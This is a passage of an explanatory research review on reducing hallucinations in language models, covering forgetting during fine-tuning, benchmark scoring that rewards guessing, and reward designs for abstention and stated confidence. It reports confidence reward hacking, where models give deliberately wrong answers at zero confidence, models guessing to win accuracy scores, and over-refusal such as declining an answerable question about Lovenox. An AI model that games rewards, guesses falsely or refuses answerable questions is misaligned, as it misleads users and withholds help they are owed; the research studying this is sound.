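In a simplified version of the model, the early training steps shift all the old representations in the same direction, towards the new answers. This shift hides the old facts but leaves the differences between their representations mostly intact. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift starts to interfere with them, and training partly reverses it. The lasting loss comes from smaller changes to the representations of individual facts, which keep accumulating. When the new facts resembled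 both groups equally, Palit and colleagues saw only a slow, steady decline. Kaplan and colleagues spread their invented places evenly over countries, so their results with city-like names probably reflect mostly the lasting loss.

KnownPatch, a remedy from Dang and colleagues, offers evidence that a model keeps at least some old facts when it learns new ones. They trained a model on new facts, then on a small batch of known ones. When the known facts made up 20% of the training data, the model was nearly as accurate on the test facts as one trained only on known facts. Accuracy also recovered for types of fact that the final batch did not cover. The batch could hardly have retaught those facts, so it probably made them accessible again.

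Researchers disagree about where in the network the damage happens. Dang and colleagues found that learning new facts weakened the model's attention to the name in the question, and that limiting how much the attention layers' output changed reduced forgetting. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues found that attention patterns stayed stable while recall of old facts collapsed. They reproduced the collapse in a small network with no attention layers, which points to the feed-forward layers, where models are thought to store many of their facts. Kaplan and colleagues' results also point there, since training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training the whole model. Both findings could be right, because changes in one type of layer alter what the other receives.

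### Attention-only tuning and self-distillation

If learning new facts causes the damage, a developer who doesn't need those facts can try to stop the model from learning them. Kaplan and colleagues did this by training only the attention layers, which pass information between the words of a text. The model still learned the question format, but it learned just 1% of the unknown facts and kept most of its old ones.

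The remedy was less reliable in larger models. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, training all the weights in the attention layers no longer prevented forgetting, so Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to one of the weight matrices in each attention layer.

Self-distillation is for developers who do want the new facts. It adds a second term to the training loss:

L = L_task + λ × L_distill

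The task loss, L_task, is the usual one, which makes each token of the training answer more probable. The distillation loss, L_distill, compares the model with a "teacher", a frozen copy of itself from early in training. At each token it measures the difference between their predicted probabilities:

L_distill = τ² × average over tokens of KL(teacher ‖ current model)

KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The temperature τ makes both sets sharper or flatter before the comparison, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5. They trained the teacher for one epoch on known facts only, long enough for it to learn the question format.

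The next table compares the remedies on the original test with 8,000 unknown facts. LoRA trains a small set of added weights. The weight penalty keeps all the weights close to an earlier copy, and elastic weight consolidation mainly protects the weights that seem important for old facts.

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on known test facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
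| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Weight penalty | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Ordinary tuning, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Self-distillation cut the loss from about 15 points to 2 while the model learned almost as many new facts. In the associative-memory account, interference changes the scores of competing answers. The distillation term constrains those scores directly, while a weight penalty treats harmless and harmful changes alike, which may explain why distillation works better. Kaplan and colleagues also found that applying the term to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked as well as the full version, while applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect.

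The choice of teacher also matters, since using a copy of the model from before any fine-tuning slowed the learning of new facts. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on questions about recent news. All but the weakest penalty for departing from the untuned model reduced the number of new facts learned.

Several other methods are also called self-distillation, and not all of them protect truthfulness. In Zhu and colleagues' own method, the teacher model's prompt includes the right answer. They tested it with TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions. After training on the news, Qwen2.5-3B's score fell from 58.6% to 36.8% with ordinary tuning and to 36.5% with their method. With an earlier method, SDFT, the score fell less, to 53.9%, but the model answered only 10% of the news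 questions correctly, compared with 37% after ordinary tuning.

*MixSD* (2026) reports better results with training answers that the model partly writes itself. For each token, the method randomly chooses between the model's prediction with the new fact in the prompt and its prediction without it. Qwen3-8B learned 97% of a set of invented facts this way, and its average on five tests of maths, coding and general knowledge stayed at about 72%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered that average to 46%. These tests provide little evidence about truthfulness, but the results suggest that adding facts can damage much more than a model's knowledge of other facts.

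### A test on instruction data

Most instruction data doesn't consist of bare facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. They measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval, in which another language model compares the model's answers with reference answers. The score is the share of wins plus half the share of ties. They measured forgetting with 229 questions about held-out facts that the base model knew.

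| Configuration | AlpacaEval, after epoch 4 | Accuracy on known facts, after epoch 5 | Change from best accuracy in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Ordinary tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 points |

Self-distillation appears to keep all the helpfulness of ordinary tuning and avoid most of the forgetting. Training only the attention layers protected the facts slightly better but reduced helpfulness somewhat. However, the AlpacaEval scores come from only 200 instructions, and the base model's score varied from 37.8% to 39.8% between runs, so the difference between 50.5% and 52.3% is too small to mean much.

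The forgetting was also milder than it looks from the last column. Ordinary tuning ended only 2.6 points below the base model, or about six questions. After three epochs it had reached the best accuracy, 86.9%, which was higher than either remedy's final score. A developer who had stopped then would have seen no forgetting. The remedies would be most useful to someone who needs longer training or doesn't know when to stop.

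The AlpacaEval score is based on which answers the judge prefers, and the factual test uses short questions, so neither measures whether the statements in the model's long answers were true.

### Adapting the learning rate

FINCH, a method from Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, changes only the size of each training step. It starts from an upper limit on how much one step can raise the model's loss on old tasks:

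forgetting per step ≤ C₁ × η × √loss + C₂ × η² × loss

The loss on the right is the model's current error on the new training examples, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. With a fixed learning rate η, the limit is highest when the examples are most surprising to the model, usually at the start of training. FINCH therefore sets

η = η_base ÷ √(recent average loss)

and caps the result. The model takes small steps while the new facts are unfamiliar and larger ones as it learns them. The limit doesn't show how much a model will actually forget, and the proof covers a simpler training algorithm than the one used in the experiments, so the evidence for FINCH is mainly experimental.

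Prashant and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. They then tested it on TruthfulQA, where it also had to state its confidence in its answers, and on HaluEval, where it had to pick out the false answer from a pair. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an increase means worse calibration.

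| Method | Accuracy on new facts | Change in TruthfulQA | Change in HaluEval | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 83.5% | −13.9 | −9.8 | +14.7 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −16.4 | −4.3 | +14.9 |
| Skipping surprising tokens | 53.8% | −0.7 | +3.7 | +1.9 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | −2.6 | +3.3 | +9.1 |

The model scored 53.5% on the new facts before training, so skipping surprising tokens prevented most of the damage only by keeping the model from learning them. A small fixed learning rate also fell short, with an accuracy of 65.8%. FINCH learned as much as ordinary tuning and lost far less on TruthfulQA. It protected calibration much less effectively, which matters if users rely on the model's stated confidence.

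The comparison did not include self-distillation, so these results don't show which of the two methods works better. They also measure something slightly different from Kaplan and colleagues' test. A lower TruthfulQA score means the model chose common falsehoods more often, which could happen without it forgetting any particular fact.

### Forgotten facts and facts never known

The evidence for forgetting is strong, but it doesn't contradict the invention account, because a model can forget where Milan is and also learn to make up birthdays for obscure athletes. Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. The invention account is mainly about questions that the model could never answer, such as when Maja Jager was born.

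The experiment with random identifiers shows that a habit of guessing doesn't explain the loss of known facts, though such a habit may still have formed. A model trained on a million identifiers might well name a country for an identifier it has never seen, but Kaplan and colleagues didn't test this.

Their remedies may also do little to stop the model from making up answers. In self-distillation, the teacher has learned to answer every question, so staying close to it doesn't teach the model to abstain. Attention-only tuning could even make the problem worse, because the model trains on thousands of answers that it can't absorb, and Schulman expected models to learn to guess under those conditions.

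Which problem matters more probably depends on the question. Forgetting can't explain most errors in biographies of people the base model barely knew, but it could explain new mistakes about famous places. Removing unfamiliar claims, as UNIT-cut and Recall Rewrite do, should reduce both problems, so their gains don't favour either explanation. UNIT-ref keeps those claims, so the risk of forgetting remains. Since self-distillation changes the loss and UNIT-ref changes the training answers, a developer could try combining them.

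## The case that scoring rules reward guessing, and training that penalises wrong answers

Explanations based on unfamiliar facts and on forgetting both attribute hallucinations to the training answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the blame lies with how developers score their models. The paper, published in *Nature*, expands a preprint from the same team at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. Under the usual scoring, a model that guesses does better than one that says it doesn't know, so developers who choose models by score end up with models that guess. If that is right, changing the scoring should reduce guessing. Several groups have tried this by penalising wrong answers during reinforcement learning.

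### Why guessing pays

Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 20% chance of giving the right birth year for each of a hundred obscure athletes. If it guesses every time, it will earn about 20 points and state about 80 false years, whereas it will earn nothing by always abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of scoring, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is.

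One comparison of two OpenAI models uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models first received the plain questions, then the same questions with a note that only right answers earn credit, so they should guess if unsure.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
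| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction to guess, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 and o4-mini −56.2. GPT-5-mini also scored higher when both models were told to guess, so its accuracy had been lower because it abstained, and probably not because it knew less.

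### Errors that start in pretraining

Scoring can't explain every hallucination, because a base model makes false statements before anyone has tuned it to do well on a test. Kalai and colleagues explain these errors by comparing writing with a simpler task, which is to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. Half of the statements come from the training data, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are random falsehoods. Any language model can do this sorting, by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above some cut-off. If it sorts badly, it must be giving too much probability to false statements, and it will sometimes write them. The relationship is

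error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of invalid ones) − δ

where δ measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model and the training data produce statements above the cut-off. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

Birthdays are hard for the model because they follow no pattern, so it can't tell which unseen ones are correct. Each person also has 364 wrong birthdays for one right one, which makes the middle term tiny. A further theorem gives a rough minimum for the model's error rate on birthdays, equal to the share of birthday facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of them appear once, the base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The facts seen only once matter because they indicate how many others the data missed. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training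 data doesn't remove the problem.

The theorem gives only a minimum, and models can do much worse. Books and articles usually appear on many web pages, yet models have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

The result also applies only to calibrated models. In the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this point to answer researchers who think hallucinations are inevitable. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. It would imitate human text poorly, but later training doesn't have to preserve that imitation. Kalai and colleagues therefore ask why later training hasn't done more to stop the guessing.

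### What the benchmarks reward

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks. Eight came from two leaderboards that combine existing tests, and the others were SWE-bench, a programming test, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten give no credit for "I don't know".

The exception is WildBench, in which a language model marks replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with some faults, such as hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. WildBench also comes closest of the ten to testing the long answers that instruction tuning is meant to produce.

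Humanity's Last Exam reports a calibration error next to its accuracy score. Kalai and colleagues argue that this does not solve the problem, because a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time and still have a perfect calibration score.

The survey is good evidence of what the tests reward, at least as of mid-2025, but weaker evidence of why models guess. Kalai and colleagues infer that developers optimise for these scores, and they don't trace any model's guessing to a leaderboard. Reinforcement learning allows a more direct test of whether scoring rules cause guessing, because the scoring rule is also the training signal.

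### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues doubt that creating more hallucination benchmarks would be enough, because a model that abstains to do well on those would still lose points on all the others. They propose changing the existing tests to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in each question. They call this an "open rubric" in the *Nature* paper, and in the preprint they call the required level of certainty an explicit confidence target. Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties and explained them in the instructions.

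Call the target p. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −p/(1 − p). If the model has a chance q of being right, answering earns on average

q × 1 − (1 − q) × p/(1 − p) = (q − p) ÷ (1 − p)

The expected score is positive only when q is greater than p, so the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds the target and abstain otherwise. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The preprint gives this penalty as 2 by mistake.) A model with a 0.6 chance of being right should abstain, because answering would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average. With a 0.8 chance it should answer, because it would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. A target of 0 has no penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy, while a target of 0.9 has a penalty of 9.

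The rule determines how a model should use its estimate of q, but it doesn't make that estimate more accurate. A model that assigns 90% probability to a false birth year will still state it when the target is 0.75.

Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics on SimpleQA with four leading models of early 2026 to see whether the scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple check against hallucinations. The model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its two answers disagree. The arrows run from the score without the check to the score with it, where 1 is perfect.

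| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Accuracy, scoring stated | Penalty of 1, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

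As the first column shows, the check reduced wrong answers in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy would leave it out. When the scoring was included in the question, the check helped every model.

Part of that improvement comes from a change in the check itself. When there was no penalty, the instructions told the model never to abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers instead. The third column also shows that a penalty favours the check even when the model isn't told about it. The experiment is therefore somewhat stronger evidence for penalising errors than for announcing the penalty. Still, telling GPT-5 the rules was enough on its own to raise its score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

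### Objections to the proposal

Kalai and colleagues argue that more knowledge and web search will not fully solve the problem. Some questions will always lack an available answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it, and accuracy scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing.

They concede more to the objection that the tests would become less realistic. People rarely put a confidence threshold in their questions, so a model could learn to be careful only when it sees one. Test designers could instead leave the penalty unstated and set it to match the harm a mistake would cause, so that a wrong weight limit for a lift loses more points than a wrong guess about an acronym. This would test whether the model can judge the stakes, but the designers would have to agree on how bad each mistake is.

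Sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is also crude. It has no category for a hedged answer such as "probably 1991, but check", which is often the most useful thing a model could write. Kalai and colleagues accept this and would like to see tests that handle such answers.

### TruthRL and a fixed penalty

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for wrong answers to training. A right answer receives a reward of 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above a fixed threshold of 50%.

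The training used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer receives a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Answers with above-average rewards become more probable, and those with below-average rewards become less probable.

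When a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention, right-or-wrong scoring gives both −1, so neither scores above average and the model learns nothing from the group. Under TruthRL, the abstention scores higher than the wrong answer and becomes more probable. In a group where most answers are right, abstaining scores below average and becomes less probable. The model therefore learns which questions to decline from its own successes and failures, so nobody has to sort the questions beforehand, as in R-Tuning.

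The next table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B answering without documents, averaged over four sets of short factual questions. The net score, which Wei and colleagues call truthfulness, is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | −20.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | −50.3 |
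| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | −13.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, right or wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | −26.7 |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 10.5 |

The last two rows are the best evidence here for Kalai and colleagues' argument. Both models had the same kind of training, but only one was rewarded more for abstaining than for answering wrongly. The other stopped abstaining altogether. This fits the earlier finding by Kang and colleagues that a model guesses on unfamiliar questions if abstaining is penalised as much as an error.

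TruthRL lost very few right answers. R-Tuning abstained about as often but lost more, because it more often abstained on questions it could have answered. When the prompts included retrieved documents, TruthRL cut wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8% and raised right ones from 37.7% to 44.4%. On hard questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the models with no way to express doubt were wrong nearly every time.

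On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, the TruthRL model had a net score of −7.7 without documents, lower than the 0 it would have scored by always abstaining. Only about a third of the answers it gave were right, well below the 50% its reward required.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. On CRAG, the question set used for training, it abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions, and about 68%, 74% and 76% of the answers it gave were right. A reward of 0 gave the highest net score, so they conclude that it works best. But the net score also counts an abstention as 0, which favours the model trained with that reward. A hospital might prefer the most cautious model and a quiz player the least cautious, and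 because the reward is fixed during training, each would need a separately trained model.

### RLCR and rewards for stated confidence

Another option is for the model to state how sure it is and leave the decision to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and it earns

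reward = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with 90% confidence earns −0.81. Stating 20% confidence instead would earn 0.36 for a right answer and −0.04 for a wrong one.

If the model's real chance of being right is q, its average reward is highest when it states c = q, and that average is q². The formula therefore rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately and, because q² rises with q, for finding the answer most likely to be right.

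Not every reward that encourages honesty has this second property. Damani and colleagues compared the squared penalty with a logarithmic one on a toy prediction task. With the logarithmic penalty, the model learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy. With the squared penalty, it reached 34.4% accuracy with a calibration error of only 0.02. The logarithmic result shows in training the same loophole that Kalai and colleagues saw in calibration scores.

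In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied when models exploit such reward functions, a problem they call confidence reward hacking. A reward is safe from this only if honest confidence earns the most and an honest model earns more when it is more likely to be right. Doubling RLCR's squared penalty breaks the second condition. An honest model with probability q of being right then earns 2q² − q on average. This is negative when q is below 0.5, so the model does better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. With the logarithmic penalty, the same is true when q is below about 0.65.

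They tested this with Qwen 2.5 3B on two datasets. HotpotQA-Modified asks questions about a set of passages, some of which have been removed, and DeepMath contains maths problems. The table gives the model's accuracy after training.

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
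| RLCR with double penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Squared penalty, no reward for being right | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On HotpotQA-Modified, the two unsafe rewards in the third and fourth rows harmed performance proportionally more on hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some models eventually replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On another maths set, BigMath, where the model could solve most of the easier problems, doubling the penalty made almost no difference. A developer who tested an unsafe reward only on easy questions could therefore miss the problem.

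A safe reward doesn't guarantee good results either. Tan and colleagues designed several rewards that meet both conditions but punish overconfidence and underconfidence to different degrees. The models' confidence mostly shifted in the direction each reward encouraged. The reward that punished overconfidence most heavily produced good calibration on BigMath, but it reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%, a loss the theory doesn't predict.

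### Training a model to follow a target

RLCR still needs a separate step to turn a stated confidence into a decision about whether to answer. A model that followed Kalai and colleagues' explicit confidence targets would make that decision itself, at whatever confidence level the user set. In 2025 Jiayun Wu and colleagues (a different group from the developers of UNIT-cut) tried to train such a model with GRPO, putting a random target p in each prompt and penalising wrong answers by p/(1 − p). The model hallucinated at about the same rate whatever the target, which they attributed to noise from training on so many targets at once. Mohamadi and colleagues, in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), argued that one model doesn't have the capacity to serve every risk preference, and trained a separate model for each penalty.

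He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The table shows what happens at two targets if half of a group's answers are right and half are wrong.

| Target | Rewards, right and wrong | Minus the average | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
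| 0.9 | 1 and −9 | 5 and −5 | 1 and −1 |

The higher target has a penalty nine times as large, but the division removes the difference, so the model receives the same training signal in both cases. This happens in every group with only two different rewards. If a fraction ρ of the answers earn the higher reward, the final values are √((1 − ρ)/ρ) and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)), neither of which depends on p. Groups in which all the answers earn the same reward give no signal. Only groups that contain a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention preserve some information about the target, and these were rare and became rarer during training. Increasing the group size from 8 to 16 didn't help.

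The first of two changes in the RLEC method is to subtract the average without dividing by the standard deviation. When a group contains wrong answers and abstentions, the push towards abstaining is then much stronger at a target of 0.9 than at 0.5. But the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 1, so a few questions with high targets could dominate training.

The second change therefore shrinks the rewards at high targets. RLEC multiplies all three rewards by (1 − p)ᵇ, where the developer chooses b. A right answer then earns (1 − p)ᵇ, a wrong one −p(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ and an abstention still 0. Multiplying them by the same positive number doesn't affect which choice is best, so the model should still answer when q is greater than p.

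At a target of 0.9, setting b to 0 gives rewards of 1 and −9 for correct and wrong answers, and setting it to 1 gives 0.1 and −0.9. With b fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish the targets early, but its abstention rate swung sharply during training. Training was steadier with b fixed at 1, but the model barely distinguished the targets. RLEC raises b from 0 to 1 in equal steps during training, so that the model first learns to distinguish the targets and then trains more steadily.

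He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on 15,000 maths problems and 15,000 questions about supplied passages. They tested the models on eight benchmarks of maths, science and factual knowledge. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate went from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered went from about 68% to 81%. Jiayun Wu and colleagues' method and TruthRL hardly responded to the target under the same conditions. The RLEC results are therefore good evidence that one model can follow different targets, but not that it meets them, since 81% is well short of the 90% target.

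He and colleagues also retrained RLCR on the same data and had it abstain whenever its stated confidence was below the target. The shortfall in the table is how far accuracy fell below the target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. The score is 1 − p for a right answer, −p for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. All figures weight the eight benchmarks equally.

| Model | Training | Accuracy when it must answer | Shortfall | Score |
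|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Right or wrong only | 47.1% | 15.1 points | 0.072 |
| 4B | RLCR | 46.4% | 15.6 points | 0.173 |
| 4B | RLEC | 46.6% | 11.4 points | 0.153 |
| 30B | Right or wrong only | 52.3% | 13.0 points | 0.088 |
| 30B | RLCR | 52.1% | 9.2 points | 0.146 |
| 30B | RLEC | 52.4% | 8.3 points | 0.188 |

Both methods improved the score without reducing the models' accuracy much. The smaller RLCR model's shortfall is overstated because He and colleagues count accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing. Answering nothing at the 0.9 target therefore adds 9 points to a benchmark's shortfall. RLCR's shortfall was exactly 9.0 on four of the eight benchmarks, probably just because it answered nothing at that target. The zero-accuracy convention accounts for most of RLEC's lead at this size.

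RLEC and RLCR are closely related. RLCR's reward equals twice the score in the table, averaged over every target from 0 to 1, as He and colleagues prove. In theory, then, training a model to state its confidence honestly has the same goal as training it to follow any target. The 30-billion-parameter models trained with the two methods also had about the same error rate when they answered the same share of questions. RLEC's advantage is finer control. The RLEC model responded to changes of 0.01 in the target on hard maths problems, while the RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1.

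The details of the schedule matter less than the first change. Keeping b at 0.5 throughout gave the smaller model a lower shortfall (9.4 points) and a higher score (0.165) than the schedule did. He and colleagues preferred the schedule because it kept slightly more accuracy. They trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

### From short answers to long ones

The same incentive to guess applies to long answers, and it may be stronger there. If developers chose models only by Wu, Ni and colleagues' informativeness score, which ignores correctness, they would directly reward models for making things up.

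The remedies are harder to apply to answers that make many claims, because they all need a single verdict of right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues suggest in the preprint that a biography with even one falsehood could count as an error, though they add that it would be natural to consider degrees of error. If a biography makes 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is only about 36%. With a confidence target of 0.75, the model should refuse to write it, even though 19 of the claims would be true on average. Applying the rule to whole answers would therefore cause many over-refusals.

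Applying the rule to each claim makes more sense. Leaving a claim out would count as abstaining, and the model would include a claim only if its chance of being true exceeded the target. A model that was 90% sure Maja Jager is an archer and 20% sure of her birth year would give her sport and omit the year. UNIT-cut has a similar aim, but its cut-off is fixed before training, whereas a user could move a target up or down. Adding up the points would also reward detail, since every claim likely enough to be true raises the total. This includes obvious claims that nobody needs, so a model could earn points by padding.

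This kind of training would need a fact-checker to mark every claim, and the fact-checker's mistakes would become part of the reward. Tan and colleagues limit their own study to answers that are entirely right or entirely wrong. They cite a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues that adds a confidence score to each sentence of a longer text, then uses the logarithmic penalty to reward that score according to whether the sentence is correct. Kang and colleagues' results on biographies are earlier evidence that reinforcement learning can help with long answers.

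Biographies also depend on recalling obscure facts, and confidence targets worked worst on questions of that kind. On SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the larger RLEC model got 8.3% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it was free to abstain, it did so often, which gave it a better score than the model trained only on right and wrong (−0.13 compared with −0.31). But the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable, since its average shortfall of 36.8 points implies that only about 9% of them were right. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions mostly reflect missing knowledge, which gives the model less information for deciding whether to answer.

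## Whether helpfulness and truthfulness really conflict

A confidence target lets a user choose between more answers and fewer errors, which assumes that nobody can have both. One view is that any request for detail forces this choice, because a model always knows some facts better than others. Another is that most of the apparent conflict comes from poor training data and from how researchers score helpfulness and truthfulness. Counts of the true and false claims in models' answers partly support both views. The conflict is real, but ordinary instruction-tuned models make so many avoidable errors that they can often become more truthful with little loss of helpfulness.

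### What one more detail costs

Suppose a model could make five claims about Maja Jager, with a 95% chance of being right about her sport, 90% about her nationality, 70% about her home town, 40% about her coach and 20% about her year of birth. If it gives only her sport and nationality, on average 92.5% of its claims will be true and the reader will learn 1.85 true facts. If it makes all five claims, on average 63% will be true and the reader will learn 3.15 true facts. When a model starts with the claims it is most likely to get right, each further claim can only lower the average share that are true. Training can remove this conflict only if it also fills the gaps in the model's knowledge.

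However, an ordinary instruction-tuned model doesn't choose its claims this carefully. It might give the year of birth and leave out the nationality. Replacing the year with the nationality would then make the answer more truthful and no less detailed. How much the goals conflict in practice depends on how many of these poor choices remain.

Becker and colleagues found the unavoidable kind of conflict when they varied the strictness of Recall Rewrite, which edits the training answers to remove claims that the base model can't reliably recall. Each version of the training data had 100 refusals, so the versions differed mainly in the filter. One filter ignored any answers from the base model that contradicted a claim, and the model trained on that version made 6,877 supported claims on WildHalu, 80.5% of its total. A stricter filter rejected a claim after a single contradictory answer, and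 the resulting model made 5,312 supported claims, 84.3% of its total. The model trained with the stricter filter therefore made about 700 fewer unsupported claims, but also about 1,600 fewer supported ones.

UNIT-cut, which uses token probabilities to find uncertain claims, beat the looser filter on both measures, with 8,111 supported claims on the same prompts and a share of 81.2%. On Biography, even the stricter Recall Rewrite rule, which required more correct answers, raised the number of supported claims from the default's 2,989 to 3,198 and increased the share.

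### How refusals raise FActScore

Becker and colleagues' version of FActScore counts a refusal as fully supported, so

FActScore = (100 × number of refusals + sum of the scores of all answers) ÷ number of prompts

A model that declined every prompt would score 100. The Recall Rewrite model scored 76.4 on Biography after declining 252 of the 500 people, while the ordinary model scored 34.1 and declined 4. Refusals contributed 50.4 of Recall Rewrite's 76.4 points, so the 248 biographies it wrote must have averaged about 52%.

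Most of this 42-point lead disappears when the models are compared on the same people. In the biographies that each model wrote, the gap in the share of supported claims was 20 points, and part of that came from obscure people whom only the ordinary model described. A fairer comparison covers only the 248 people whom both models described. For them, the ordinary model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography (48.5% true), and the Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false (56.3% true), a gap of about 8 points.

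Models with similar FActScores can also differ greatly in how much information they give the reader. On Biography, Qwen's official assistant scored 79.3 and Recall Rewrite scored 76.4, a difference that Becker and colleagues found was not significant. But the official assistant made more than twice as many supported claims.

Many of the refusals were still good decisions. For 224 of the 252 people the Recall Rewrite model declined, fewer than 40% of the ordinary model's claims were true. By subtraction, the ordinary model made about 1,400 true claims and 5,100 false ones about the people on that list. Someone who asks about Jager is better off with a refusal than with a biography of an invented Swedish singer. The ordinary model was mostly right about only one of the people declined, the Brazilian politician Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

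The refusals on WildHalu are harder to defend. There were 55, and in 8 of them at least 70% of the ordinary model's claims were true. When asked about Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, the ordinary model made 21 claims, all supported, while the Recall Rewrite model replied that it had insufficient information.

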